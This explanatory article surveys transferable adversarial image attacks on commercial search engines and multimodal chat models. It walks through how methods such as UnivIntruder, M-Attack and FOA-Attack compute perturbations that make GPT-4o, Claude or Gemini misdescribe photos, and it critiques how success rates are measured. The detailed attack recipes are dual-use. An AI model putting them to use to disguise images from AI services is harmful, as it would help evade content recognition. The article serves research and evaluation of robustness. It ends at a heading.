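In one of the researchers' examples of a successful attack, a perturbed photo of a pizza brought up a hen on Google, a bantam on Baidu, and chickens on Taobao and JD. Claude 3.5 described chickens in a farm or barn, and GPT-4 described three chickens behind a wire fence. For a perturbed photo of a spider on its web, Google and Baidu returned chicken breeds, while Taobao and JD returned pheasants. GPT-4's description still included the web, but as something digitally imposed on a picture of a hen. As with the monkey, the researchers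 selected these examples for display.

Strong laboratory results did not reliably predict results on the commercial services. A rival method called FFT led a VGG classifier to label the monkey photo "hen" with 81% confidence, compared with 35% for UnivIntruder. FFT's version of the photo did not change the results on any of the four search engines, although Claude 3.5 did identify it as a young chicken. Another rival, CGNC, nearly matched UnivIntruder on the public classifiers at 16/255, averaging 28.5% with an ImageNet classifier as its surrogate, but it averaged 11% on the commercial services.

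This is probably because the surrogate models that rival methods usually rely on were trained on the same ImageNet photos as the models attacked in the lab. A perturbation can transfer between such models by exploiting patterns they all learned from those photos. Commercial services were trained on other data, which is the situation UnivIntruder was designed for. The comparison may still overstate UnivIntruder's advantage somewhat, because its developers ran the rival methods themselves, and those methods were built to attack classifiers.

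The choice of photos may also have helped. Ideally, the attacker would know which labels the victim system chooses between, but nobody outside Google has a complete list of what its image search can recognise. The "hen" perturbation came from the ImageNet experiments and used ImageNet's labels as the alternatives, and it is impressive that this was enough. However, the 100 test photos also came from ImageNet, so those labels already included the name of whatever each photo showed. Photos of things outside those 1,000 categories might be harder to disguise.

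Xu and colleagues also compared UnivIntruder with an older method, AdvEmbed, which only aligns the image's embedding with the target's. In a case study, UnivIntruder fooled two open systems built on CLIP, as well as GPT-4 and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3, while AdvEmbed fooled only the two open systems. A case study can't give a success rate, but the result fits the ablation, in which attacks that simply moved towards the target concept transferred badly.

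An attacker who can send some queries can also use the universal perturbation as a starting point. The researchers tested this on a public ResNet-50 classifier with Sign Flip Attack, a query-based method that randomly reverses parts of the perturbation and keeps the changes that help. Starting from UnivIntruder's perturbation reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. Half the photos needed no more than 12 queries, which would be hard to distinguish from normal use, but some remained very difficult and raised the average.

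### Why the rates differ between services

The researchers offer only conjecture about the reasons for some of the differences, because the companies haven't published their systems' designs. They suggest Baidu was the easiest search engine to fool because its whole-image classifier may resemble CLIP more closely than the object detectors they believe the other three use.

This explanation fits Google better than JD. With only 100 photos, each rate has a margin of error of about 7 to 10 percentage points, so the gap between JD's 79% and Baidu's 84% could be due to chance. If object detection protected Google, it should have protected JD too. Google's 53% probably reflects a real difference, but the cause could be its encoder, its index, or the way it handles uploads.

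The researchers note that GPT-4o handles images and text in one model, but describe GPT-4 as relying on a separate image model that converts pictures into embeddings. They think this makes GPT-4 worse at complex visual tasks, including noticing the attack. GPT-4o recognised the hen as an unnatural layer over the photo in 24% of cases, compared with 10% for GPT-4 and none for Claude 3.5. The researchers counted these cases as failed attacks.

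The perturbation seems to have affected all three chat models about equally. In the researchers' breakdown, the hen appeared in 80% of Claude 3.5's answers, 78% of GPT-4o's and 74% of GPT-4's, including answers that identified it as an overlay. GPT-4o's lower success rate therefore seems to come from recognising the hen as an overlay more often, not from missing it. That is consistent with the researchers' account, but the difference in recognition could also come from different training data or a habit of giving more detailed answers.

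### One target and one moment

All the commercial rates are for "hen", the easiest of the five ImageNet targets in the laboratory tests. At 32/255, the average success rate on public classifiers was 69.7% for "hen", 69.1% for "sombrero", 67.0% for "jeans" and 64.4% for "amphibious vehicle", but only 23.0% for "Labrador retriever". On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the rate was 93.6% for "bicycle" and 40.5% for "road". The researchers think that some categories depend on features such as colour that a faint perturbation can't easily imitate. The success rate on Google might therefore be well below 53% for a target such as "Labrador retriever".

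The tests also cover the services only as they were before 26 May 2025, when the researchers first posted the paper. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer chat models, and the search engines may have changed too. The researchers say they reported their findings to the companies behind the search engines and chat models, but they don't mention any reply or fix.

UnivIntruder's code and finished perturbations are public, and the paper invites readers to upload screenshots of its altered photos. Another team has rerun UnivIntruder on chat models, but nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the search-engine tests.

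### What other teams found

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used UnivIntruder as a baseline for their own universal attack in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. They chose 100 target images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and tested each perturbation on 30 photos that were not used to compute it. The victim system described both the altered photo and the target image, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counted as a success.

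UnivIntruder succeeded in 17.9% of attempts on GPT-4o, 21.1% on Gemini 2.0 and 10.9% on a Claude model, apparently Claude 4.5. The GPT-4o result is a third of the original 54%, but this doesn't show that the original figure was wrong, because the new test used a hundred varied targets instead of one easy one and defined success differently. UnivIntruder also takes its target from words, which is a disadvantage when the goal is to match a particular picture. And teams that run an older method as a baseline have little reason to tune it as carefully as their own. Still, the 54% can't be taken as the method's success rate for targets in general.

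The same study supports the broader claim that one perturbation can fool chat models on many different photos. Lu and colleagues computed each perturbation on several public encoders at once, using 20 ordinary photos for each target. On new photos, it succeeded in 61.7% of attempts on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini 2.0, but only 15.9% on Claude. When they used two photos instead of 20, the rate on GPT-4o fell to 9.0% because the perturbation fitted those two photos too closely.

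Perturbations tailored to a single photo work far less well on other photos. Those computed by FOA-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 93.0% of attempts on the photos they were made for, but in 3.3% when researchers added them to other photos. A universal perturbation succeeds less often on a given photo than a tailored one, but the attacker can reuse it on new photos without further computation.

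Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, also found universal perturbations that fool many CLIP encoders and the vision-language models built on them. Lu and colleagues point out that these attacks targeted only ten fixed text descriptions. Neither team reports tests on commercial search engines, so the evidence that one perturbation works on both search engines and chat models comes from a single study with a single target.

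## How are attacks on commercial chat models built without querying them?

Most research on fooling chat models tailors each perturbation to one photo, because tailored perturbations succeed more often than universal ones. In a comparison from March 2025, a method from 2023 fooled GPT-4o in 2% of attempts, while the newest fooled it in 95%. The improvement came from a series of changes, each addressing a reason earlier perturbations had failed to transfer.

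### Matching a picture instead of a sentence

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced the 2023 method, AttackVLM. In one of their examples, the original picture shows an armchair shaped like an avocado, and the attacker wants the model to describe "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911". The attacker can move the picture's embedding towards the embedding of that sentence. Or he can have an image generator draw the sentence first, and move the picture's embedding towards that of the drawing:

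Text matching: maximise E_I(x + δ) · E_T(t)

Image matching: maximise E_I(x + δ) · E_I(h(t))

E_I and E_T are the surrogate's image and text encoders, t is the sentence, and h(t) is the drawing. The embeddings have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine similarity.

Text matching produces much higher similarity scores on the surrogate than image matching does. On one CLIP model, unaltered photos had an average similarity of 0.14 to the target sentence. Image matching raised this to 0.30 and text matching to 0.57. But drawings of the target scored only 0.31, so text matching probably reached its much higher score by exploiting quirks of that one CLIP model.

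Image matching also worked better than text matching on other models. Zhao and colleagues measured how similar each model's answer was to the target sentence. For MiniGPT-4, an open chat model, the score was 0.42 with unaltered photos, 0.44 with text matching and 0.52 with image matching. Zhao and colleagues attribute text matching's weak results to overfitting, and later methods mostly match images.

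These scores are hard to interpret, since even an unaltered photo scores about 0.4. Xie and colleagues instead had a language model judge whether each answer matched the target. By this measure, image matching succeeded in 90.0% of attempts on the open model UniDiffuser but only 2.6% on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. In their method, Chain of Attack, a captioning model describes the altered picture after every step. The method then combines the embeddings of the picture and the caption, and moves the combination towards the target and away from the original. This raised the success rate on LLaVA, but only to 14.5%.

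Zhao and colleagues also ran a captioning model on the perturbations alone. The perturbations and their captions contained nothing related to the target, which the researchers took as a sign that these models are inherently vulnerable. Two years later, another team concluded that such attacks failed on commercial models because the perturbations lacked this content.

### The first tests on commercial chatbots

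In September 2023, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini. Their main attack was untargeted, so it only had to move the photo's embedding away from where it started:

maximise Σⱼ ‖fⱼ(x + δ) − fⱼ(x)‖² over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The sum runs over three public image encoders fⱼ: a vision transformer, CLIP and BLIP-2's encoder. The researchers optimised the perturbation for 500 rounds with a budget of 16/255. During optimisation, they also altered the photo's frequency content and looked for perturbations that exploited weaknesses shared by all three encoders.

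The researchers used 100 photos from the dataset of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, which many later studies also use. An attack succeeded only if the chatbot got the main object wrong. Mistakes about colour, background or the number of objects didn't count. The researchers then gave the same 100 adversarial images to three other chatbots.

| Chatbot | Main object wrong | Image rejected |
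|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 86% | 0% |

The error rate on unaltered photos was between 0% and 4%. Bard described a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face, and ERNIE Bot mistook a cup of coffee for a watch. Bing Chat rejected nearly a third of the images because it detected the noise. GPT-4V rejected none but often gave vague descriptions, and Dong and colleagues attribute its higher error rate to this.

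A second version of the attack used three complete open chat models as surrogates and adjusted the photo until the models were likely to produce a chosen sentence. It succeeded on Bard only 10% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest that image encoders resemble one another more than language models do, so a perturbation aimed at the encoder is more likely to transfer.

Using several encoders also helped. In a trial on 20 photos, single encoders succeeded 0% to 5% of the time, pairs 10% to 15%, and all three together 20%. That 20% is only four photos, but later studies with more photos also found that several surrogates work better than one.

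### Training a network to produce the perturbation

AttackVLM and the attack on Bard run a new optimisation for every photo. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training a neural network in advance. The network takes the CLIP embedding of any target picture, a list of 512 numbers, and outputs a perturbation that should make other photos look like that picture to a model.

Training needs no labels. The program generates a perturbation from each picture in a batch, shuffles the perturbations, and adds one to each picture. CLIP then embeds the perturbed pictures. The loss has the same form as UnivIntruder's, with the picture used to generate the perturbation as the target and the other pictures in the batch as the negative concepts. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

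The network learned from a single CLIP model, so its perturbations could easily overfit to that model. The researchers therefore trained it further on a smaller dataset, with additional encoders as surrogates. On a task where a model judges how a picture relates to a sentence, these encoders raised the attack's score from 17.5% to 44.8%. AttackVLM scored at most 6.5%.

AnyAttack's perturbation depends only on the target, so it works like a universal perturbation and can't adapt to the photo it is added to. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, describe the noise as template-like and easy to notice.

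### Why the older perturbations failed

Li and colleagues first examined failed attacks on commercial chat models. The changes to the images' colour values were spread almost evenly across the permitted range, as random noise would be, and contained little recognisable detail. The chat models often detected something odd in the images. Depending on the attack, 6% to 21% of GPT-4o's answers to failed adversarial images and 45% to 76% of Gemini 2.0's were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

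Li and colleagues concluded that moving the whole image's embedding towards the target isn't enough. Commercial models differ in their training data and design, but they all have to recognise objects, so a perturbation that contains recognisable pieces of the target should work on more of them. Their method, M-Attack, produces such pieces by comparing random parts of the altered photo with the target.

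### M-Attack step by step

The attacker starts with a source photo and a target image, both 224 by 224 pixels. In each round, the program cuts out a random rectangle covering between half and all of the source photo and enlarges it to the original size. It usually does the same to the target image. The program then embeds both images with three public CLIP models, calculates the cosine similarity between the two embeddings from each model, and averages the three results.

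To raise this average, the program adjusts the crop's colour values by the usual gradient step, here 1/255, within a budget of 16/255. The next round begins with a new random crop of the altered photo, and the program stops after 300 rounds. In symbols, the attacker solves:

maximise the average over random crops of (1/3) Σⱼ sim( fⱼ(C(x + δ)), fⱼ(C′(x_t)) ) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here fⱼ is the j-th CLIP model, x_t is the target image, and C and C′ randomly crop and resize the two images.

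A colour value can reach its limit after 16 steps in the same direction, so 300 rounds leave many more to revise it. The middle of the photo also changes more often than the edges. If the crops are square and cover at least half the area, each one contains the middle 41% of the photo's width and height, while a corner is often left out. This fits the researchers' heatmaps, which show the perturbation concentrated in the centre. Since each crop has to resemble the target by itself, the program can't rely on a pattern that works only when CLIP receives the whole photo.

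The three CLIP models divide an image into patches of different sizes (14, 16 and 32 pixels across). Li and colleagues found that models with small patches produce finer detail in the perturbation, while the model with the largest patches preserves the overall structure better.

### The closest match transferred worst

Li and colleagues compared versions of the method that cropped both images, only the source photo, only the target image, or neither. The version without cropping brought the altered photo's embedding closest to the target's on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models. AttackVLM's text matching had shown the same pattern in 2023, with the highest score on the surrogate but weaker results on other models.

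Cropping the source photo accounted for most of the improvement, while cropping the target image added little. Rotating or shifting the photo, as UnivIntruder does, also worked fairly well because both push part of it out of view. Random colour changes did not work as well.

M-Attack also works better with larger crops. With crops of 10% to 40% of the image area, it succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With crops of 50% to 100%, the rates were 95% and 26%. Small crops probably fill the photo with fragments that don't form a single scene.

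Using one CLIP model instead of three reduced success by about 40%. The effect of removing one of the three depended on which chat model was attacked. Removing the CLIP model with the smallest patches cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 95% to 66% and on Gemini 2.0 from 78% to 39%. Removing the one with the largest patches hardly affected those two but cut the rate on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. The researchers infer that Claude depends more on the overall structure of a picture and the other two more on detail.

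Li and colleagues also sketch a proof that parts of two images can be matched at least as closely as the whole images, and present this as a reason why cropping makes the attack stronger. The argument is weak, because their own experiments show that a closer match on the surrogates doesn't make an attack transfer better. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SGHA-Attack*, offer a more practical explanation, though both could be right. They say that cropping and resizing help the perturbation withstand the processing that commercial services apply to uploaded images.

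### M-Attack's results

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack and older methods on 100 photos, again from the 2017 competition. Like Lu and colleagues, they counted an attack as successful if the similarity rating was above 0.3.

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (best of three surrogates) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Bard study's optimisation method | 9% | 4% | 5% |
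| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The low figures for the method from the Bard study are consistent with its 45% on GPT-4V, because the older test counted any wrong object as a success, while the newer test required the chosen target. M-Attack also changed the photos less than AnyAttack. Both had a budget of 16/255, but the average change to a colour value was about 8/255 for M-Attack and 12/255 for AnyAttack.

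On newer models, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models that write out their reasoning before answering resisted the attack no better. It succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1, 81% on the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 and 35% on the reasoning version of Claude 3.7. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text, after an image encoder similar to the one in the ordinary versions has already misread the picture.

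The success rate of over 90% on GPT models in the M-Attack paper's subtitle comes from tests on 100 photos. In tests on 1,000 photos, M-Attack succeeded 86.8% of the time on GPT-4o, 76.3% on Gemini 2.0 and 19.4% on Claude 3.5. AnyAttack's rates were 41.9%, 31.4% and 21.1%, so M-Attack did much better on the GPT and Gemini models but slightly worse on Claude.

A smaller perturbation budget weakened M-Attack more on some models than on others. At 8/255, it succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5. At 4/255, the rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

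The researchers tested different crop sizes and step sizes on the same three commercial models that appear in their main results, which a strict no-query attacker couldn't do. They used a smaller step size for Claude 3.5 because it worked better there, but the difference was small: 29%, compared with 26% for the usual step size. Crop size mattered more, although an attacker can now copy the published settings.

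### Matching the parts of a picture

M-Attack compares crops using a single embedding for each. CLIP's vision transformers also produce an embedding for every patch of the image, which M-Attack ignores. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* that this leaves out local detail and makes the perturbation depend too much on the surrogates. Their method, FOA-Attack, matches the patch embeddings as well.

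Many patches are nearly identical, such as those showing empty sky. The program therefore sorts each image's patch embeddings into three groups of similar ones and keeps only the centre of each group. It then has to decide which group in the altered photo should match which group in the target image. FOA-Attack treats this as an optimal transport problem, the mathematical problem of moving goods from several sources to several destinations at the lowest total cost:

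L = 1 − sim(X, Y) + η Σ C_ab π_ab

X and Y are the embeddings of the whole altered and target images. C_ab measures how poorly group a in the altered image matches group b in the target, and equals 1 minus the similarity of their centres. π_ab is the share of group a that the program assigns to group b, and η is the weight of the local part.

Suppose each image has two groups. Matching the first with the first gives a mismatch of 0.2 and the second with the second 0.3, for a total of 0.5. The crossed matches give 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 1.7. The program therefore uses a matching close to the uncrossed one and adjusts the pixels to reduce the total mismatch further. A group can match a similar one anywhere in the target image, so the two pictures don't need the same layout.

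FOA-Attack also changes the weight given to each surrogate model. M-Attack weights its CLIP models equally, so the perturbation can improve mainly against the one that is easiest to fool. FOA-Attack divides each model's current loss by its loss in the previous round and gives more weight to models with a higher ratio, because their loss is falling more slowly. If one model's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45 and another's from 0.50 to 0.49, the ratios are 0.90 and 0.98. With two models and the simplest setting, their weights become 0.96 and 1.04.

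Jia and colleagues tested FOA-Attack with 1,000 photos and 1,000 target images, and report that it outperformed earlier methods on both open and commercial models. When an attack fails, the method tries again with five groups instead of three. If it uses the victim model's answer to judge whether the first attempt failed, the reported success rate is not strictly a no-query rate.

### More crops, more surrogates and more targets

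Two later methods change other parts of M-Attack. M-Attack bases each step on one random crop, so a step that suits the current crop may partly undo the previous one. M-Attack-V2 uses several crops per step, which should make the steps more consistent. M-Attack's three surrogates were also all trained to match images with captions, so they may share weaknesses that a commercial model doesn't have. MPCAttack combines surrogates trained in different ways.

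Li and colleagues had already tried a simple way of varying the surrogates, replacing one of M-Attack's CLIP models with BLIP-2. The attack then succeeded more often on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but less often on Claude 3.5, so more varied surrogates don't help against every chat model.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) compares both methods with its own new attack, IAU-FOA, on 1,000 image pairs per victim model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open chat model, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 70.5% of the time and IAU-FOA 82.1%. This was IAU-FOA's largest lead among the six open models tested, so recent gains on open models have been much smaller than the gain from AttackVLM to M-Attack.

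Most methods aim at a single target image, which shows the target concept from one angle and in one setting, so the perturbation may copy those incidental details. To address this, Wang and colleagues' SGHA-Attack uses an image generator to make many images from the target sentence, keeps those that CLIP scores as closest to the sentence, and aims at a weighted mixture of them, with closer images getting more weight.

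The other weakness is that most methods compare only the encoder's final output. A vision transformer processes an image in many layers, from simple patterns to whole objects, and a different model may reach the same final output through different intermediate steps. SGHA-Attack therefore matches the embeddings at several intermediate layers as well. It averages the patches in each layer before comparing them, so differences in how models resize or crop the image should matter less. It also reintroduces text matching, but only alongside image matching. Wang and colleagues report that it transfers better than earlier methods to both open and commercial models.

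### Where to put the perturbation

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that perturbations also fail to transfer because models rely on different parts of the same picture. They identified the 20% of patches that mattered most to each model. To measure the overlap between two models, they divided the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap between LLaVA and two CLIP models was about 0.11, the same as for two random selections of 20%, which would share 4% of the patches and together cover 36%.

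A description of the picture helped the researchers find more useful patches. When they selected the patches that CLIP connected most strongly with it, the overlap with LLaVA's own selection rose to 0.22. Hiding these patches also damaged LLaVA's captions more than hiding the same number at random. An earlier untargeted attack had disturbed only 41% of the patches most relevant to the description and had put much of its perturbation on the background.

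Their attack, which is also untargeted, therefore gives every pixel a small basic perturbation allowance and distributes the rest according to each pixel's relevance to the caption. The budget ε is the average allowance instead of the maximum, so the most relevant pixels can change by more than ε. At the same nominal budget, the attack can change these pixels more than M-Attack or FOA-Attack can, which may explain part of any advantage over methods with a fixed maximum.

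## What does an attack success rate measure?

UnivIntruder fooled GPT-4o in 54% of attempts and M-Attack in 95%, but the two studies count successes differently. UnivIntruder counted an attempt as successful if GPT-4o's answer named a hen, while M-Attack required a language model to rate GPT-4o's descriptions of two images as similar enough. Each paper also reports a stricter count, which lowers the rate to 16% for UnivIntruder and 13% for M-Attack.

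### Special and general rates for search

Xu and colleagues sort the outcome of each search into one of four categories:

- Target category: the target concept itself, including synonyms and breeds.
- Target-like object: something else with the target's shape, texture or colours, such as a plate or purse with a hen pattern.
- Similar domain: something related to the target, such as another bird.
- Unrelated: the original object, or anything else.

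The special rate counts only the target category. The general rate also counts target-like objects and similar domains, and the figures of 53% for Google and 84% for Baidu are general rates. The special rate was above 40% on all four search engines, so on Google more than three quarters of the successes were hens or other chickens.

Even an attack that did nothing would have a general rate above zero. Birds make up 59 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so about 6% of random photos already show a bird, and searches with those photos would probably return birds. The weakest rival method on each search engine scored between 6% and 9%, so it may have had no effect. UnivIntruder's rates are far too high for this baseline to matter much.

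The general rate is too strict for some attackers. If a search with a photo of a monkey returns only cats, the attack counts as a failure because cats are unrelated to hens, but that result would satisfy someone who just wants to hide the monkey. The definitions also don't specify how to classify a page of results that mixes hens and monkeys.

### Rescoring the chat answers

For the chat models, Xu and colleagues use five categories.

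| Category | What the answer names | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Only the hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| Ambiguity | The hen and the original object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Misleading | Some third thing | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Detection | Both, with the hen as an unnatural transparent layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Resilience | Only the original object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

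The published rates of 80%, 64% and 54% add the deception and ambiguity rates together. Counting only the answers that name just the hen lowers them to 52%, 34% and 16%. The attack is then more than three times as successful on Claude 3.5 as on GPT-4o, rather than about one and a half times.

Which answers should count as successes depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to hide the original object needs an answer that doesn't mention it, which happened in 56% of cases with Claude 3.5, 40% with GPT-4 and 20% with GPT-4o. If everything except a plain description of the original object counts, the rates are 84%, 80% and 82%. The same GPT-4o answers can therefore give a success rate between 16% and 82%.

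The strict count seems the most relevant when a person reads the answer, because someone who reads that a photo shows a monkey and a hen will probably look again. But a program that searches the answer for the word "hen" won't detect the error, so the published rates are reasonable for automated uses.

The prompt's wording probably affects these numbers too. Xu and colleagues asked the models to classify the image "concisely", which encourages short answers that name one object. If the prompt asked for a detailed description, some cases of deception might become ambiguity or detection, because a longer answer can name both objects.

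### Keyword matching

Li and colleagues wanted a less subjective measure than earlier studies had used. Those studies checked whether an answer named the main object in the target image, but didn't clearly define "main object" or what counts as a match. Li and colleagues instead label each target image by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then checks which keywords match the victim system's description of the adversarial image. The keyword matching rate is:

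KMR = number of keywords matched / number of keywords for the image

They report the share of attempts that reach a KMR of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With three keywords, an answer needs one match to reach 0.25, two to reach 0.5 and all three to reach 1. They also report the more common measure, GPTScore, which is the language model's similarity rating from 0 to 1. Here are M-Attack's results by all four rules:

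| Rule for success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMR of at least 0.25 | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| KMR of at least 0.5 | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| KMR of 1 | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| GPTScore above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

On GPT-4o, 95 of 100 attempts passed the GPTScore test and 82 reached a KMR of 0.25. At least 13 descriptions therefore counted as similar to the target's even though they matched fewer than a quarter of the target image's keywords, which means none for an image with three keywords.

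A single keyword is also weak evidence that an attack worked. AttackVLM fooled these models in 0% to 2% of attempts by GPTScore, but it reached a KMR of 0.25 in 4% to 9%. Words such as "man" or "grass" fit many photos, so some of these matches are probably coincidences.

Requiring every keyword has the opposite problem, because an answer that names the main object still fails if it misses a detail. It may also favour longer answers. M-Attack's GPTScore rate was almost the same on o1 as on GPT-4o (94% and 95%), but all the keywords matched in 20% of o1's answers and 13% of GPT-4o's. The attack may have misled o1 more thoroughly, or o1 may write fuller descriptions. With 100 photos, the difference could also be due to chance.

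The choice of rule matters less when comparing attacks within one study. M-Attack beat AnyAttack on all three models by all four rules. On GPT-4o, AnyAttack's rates were 44%, 20% and 4% by the three KMR rules and 42% by GPTScore. M-Attack is therefore probably the stronger method, but these results don't show that it makes GPT-4o misread 95% of pictures in every important respect.

### Moving the GPTScore threshold

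The threshold for GPTScore differs between studies. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if its rating is above 0.3, as do Lu and colleagues. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a rating above 0.5 for its no-query attack on chat models, O-Attack, and cites FOA-Attack and MPCAttack as precedents.

The threshold determines how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match. In the judge's instructions, which Nie and colleagues print in full, a rating from 0.3 to 0.5 means that the descriptions share a general theme but differ otherwise. A rating from 0.5 to 0.7 means that they have the same subject but different perspectives or missing details, and a rating of 0.7 or higher means that their core meaning matches. If other judges use the scale in a similar way, then at a threshold of 0.3 a description of a dog on a beach would match one of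 a surfer at sea.

For a threshold τ, the success rate is:

ASR(τ) = 100/N × (number of images with sᵢ > τ)

N is the number of images and sᵢ is the rating for image i. Suppose five images have ratings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.35. The success rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.3, 60% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.8. The average rating is 0.59 regardless of the threshold, which is why Nie and colleagues report it as well.

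An appendix compares O-Attack and FOA-Attack on 19 models at success thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Both attacks' success rates fall as the threshold rises, and on many models they approach zero at the highest thresholds. O-Attack stays ahead over most of the range, so its advantage over FOA-Attack doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5. The comparison doesn't cover the other methods.

The average rating also shows roughly how good the successes are. On GPT-5.4, O-Attack had a success rate of 77.2% and an average rating of 0.65. Failures are rated from 0 to 0.5, so the successes must average between 0.69 and 0.84. On the judge's scale, a typical success therefore has at least the right subject, and most successes can't be borderline cases.

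The ranking of closely matched attacks can depend on the measure used. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, MPCAttack had a slightly higher success rate than M-Attack-V2 (76.7% versus 76.4%) but a lower average rating (0.627 versus 0.643).

### A language model as judge

The judge receives two descriptions but not the images. If the victim system describes both images vaguely, for example as "people outdoors", the descriptions can match even if the attack had no effect. A wrong description of the target image also affects the rating.

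The judge's instructions favour answers that mix the two images, because they call for a high rating when one description adds information that doesn't contradict the other. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the original photo shows a motorboat and the target shows sheep in a field. Gemini 3.1 described sheep in the back of a red Yamaha utility vehicle. Qwen 3.5 also mentioned sheep, but called the scene surreal and digitally manipulated.

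The instructions don't mention signs that the model has noticed the manipulation, so an answer like Qwen's could count as a success. Xu and colleagues would probably have classified it as detection and counted it as a failure. UnivIntruder's success rate on GPT-4o would have been 78% instead of 54% if such remarks were ignored.

Judges also make mistakes, and these distort low success rates more than high ones. Suppose the true success rate is p, the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the failures, and it wrongly rejects a share b of the successes. The measured rate is then:

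measured rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

With a = 5% and b = 10%, a true rate of 50% is measured as 47.5%, which is a small error. A true rate of 2% is measured as 6.7%, more than three times the true value. The error matters most for weak attacks and for models with strong defences.

The judge seems to rarely accept failed attacks at a threshold of 0.5. In Nie and colleagues' tests on ten commercial models, Chain of Attack had an average success rate of only 0.6%. Even if all those successes were errors, the judge would have accepted fewer than one failed attempt in a hundred. This result doesn't show how many real successes the judge rejected, or how accurate it is at a threshold of 0.3.

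Li and colleagues checked 20% of GPT-4o's keyword matching by hand. GPT-4o is also one of the models they attacked, so it judged descriptions it had written. This may not have biased the result, but a judge from another company would remove the doubt. The judge's version also matters, because a new version may use the scale differently. Nie and colleagues give exact identifiers for the victim systems and surrogates, but not for the judge.

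### How precise are the rates?

Even with a perfect judge, 100 photos give only a rough estimate. For a success rate p measured on n photos, the standard error is:

√( p(1 − p)/n )

The standard error for Google's 53% is √(0.53 × 0.47/100), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. The Wilson formula, which is slightly more accurate, gives an interval of about 43% to 62%. The same formula gives an interval of about 10% to 24% for GPT-4o's strict count of 16%.

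The chat results may be less precise than that, because Xu and colleagues may have tested 50 photos rather than the 100 they report. All 15 percentages in their breakdown of chat answers are even, which would be a strange coincidence with 100 photos but is inevitable with 50. If they used 50, the interval for GPT-4o's 54% widens from 44–63% to about 40–67%. They probably did use 100 photos to test rival methods on the same chat models, since those rates include odd numbers such as 7% and 11%.

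These intervals cover only random variation among similar photos, not the choice of target concept. That choice is a bigger source of uncertainty for UnivIntruder because all the commercial tests used "hen". In the laboratory, the researchers tested ImageNet categories 8, 208, 408, 608 and 808, so they evidently didn't pick the targets for their results. The mean success rate for these five targets on public classifiers was 59%, and the usual small-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 84% for the average target. That interval is crude because there are only five targets and the low rate for "Labrador retriever" is an outlier, but testing more photos with "hen" as the target wouldn't narrow it.

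M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% with 100 photos to 86.8% with 1,000, which shows how misleading a small test can be. The larger test has a margin of error of about 2 points. If 86.8% is the true rate, a random sample of 100 would rarely reach 95%, so the smaller sample may have been easier, or GPT-4o may have changed between the tests. Either way, the lower figure is probably the better estimate.

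Nie and colleagues used 1,000 photos and 1,000 target images for their main results, so those rates average over many targets and have a margin of error of no more than about 3 points. But most of the rates for weaker versions of O-Attack and for smaller budgets are whole numbers, which suggests they come from tests on 100 photos. Small differences in these comparisons mean little, such as the difference between O-Attack's rates on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with eight random crops per step (79%) and with ten (81.6%).

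A success rate per attempt can also understate the threat from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 58% of the time (1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.58). Real attempts aren't independent, because a photo that resists one attack may well resist the next, but an attacker who can choose among many photos needs only one that works.

### Which product did the researchers test?

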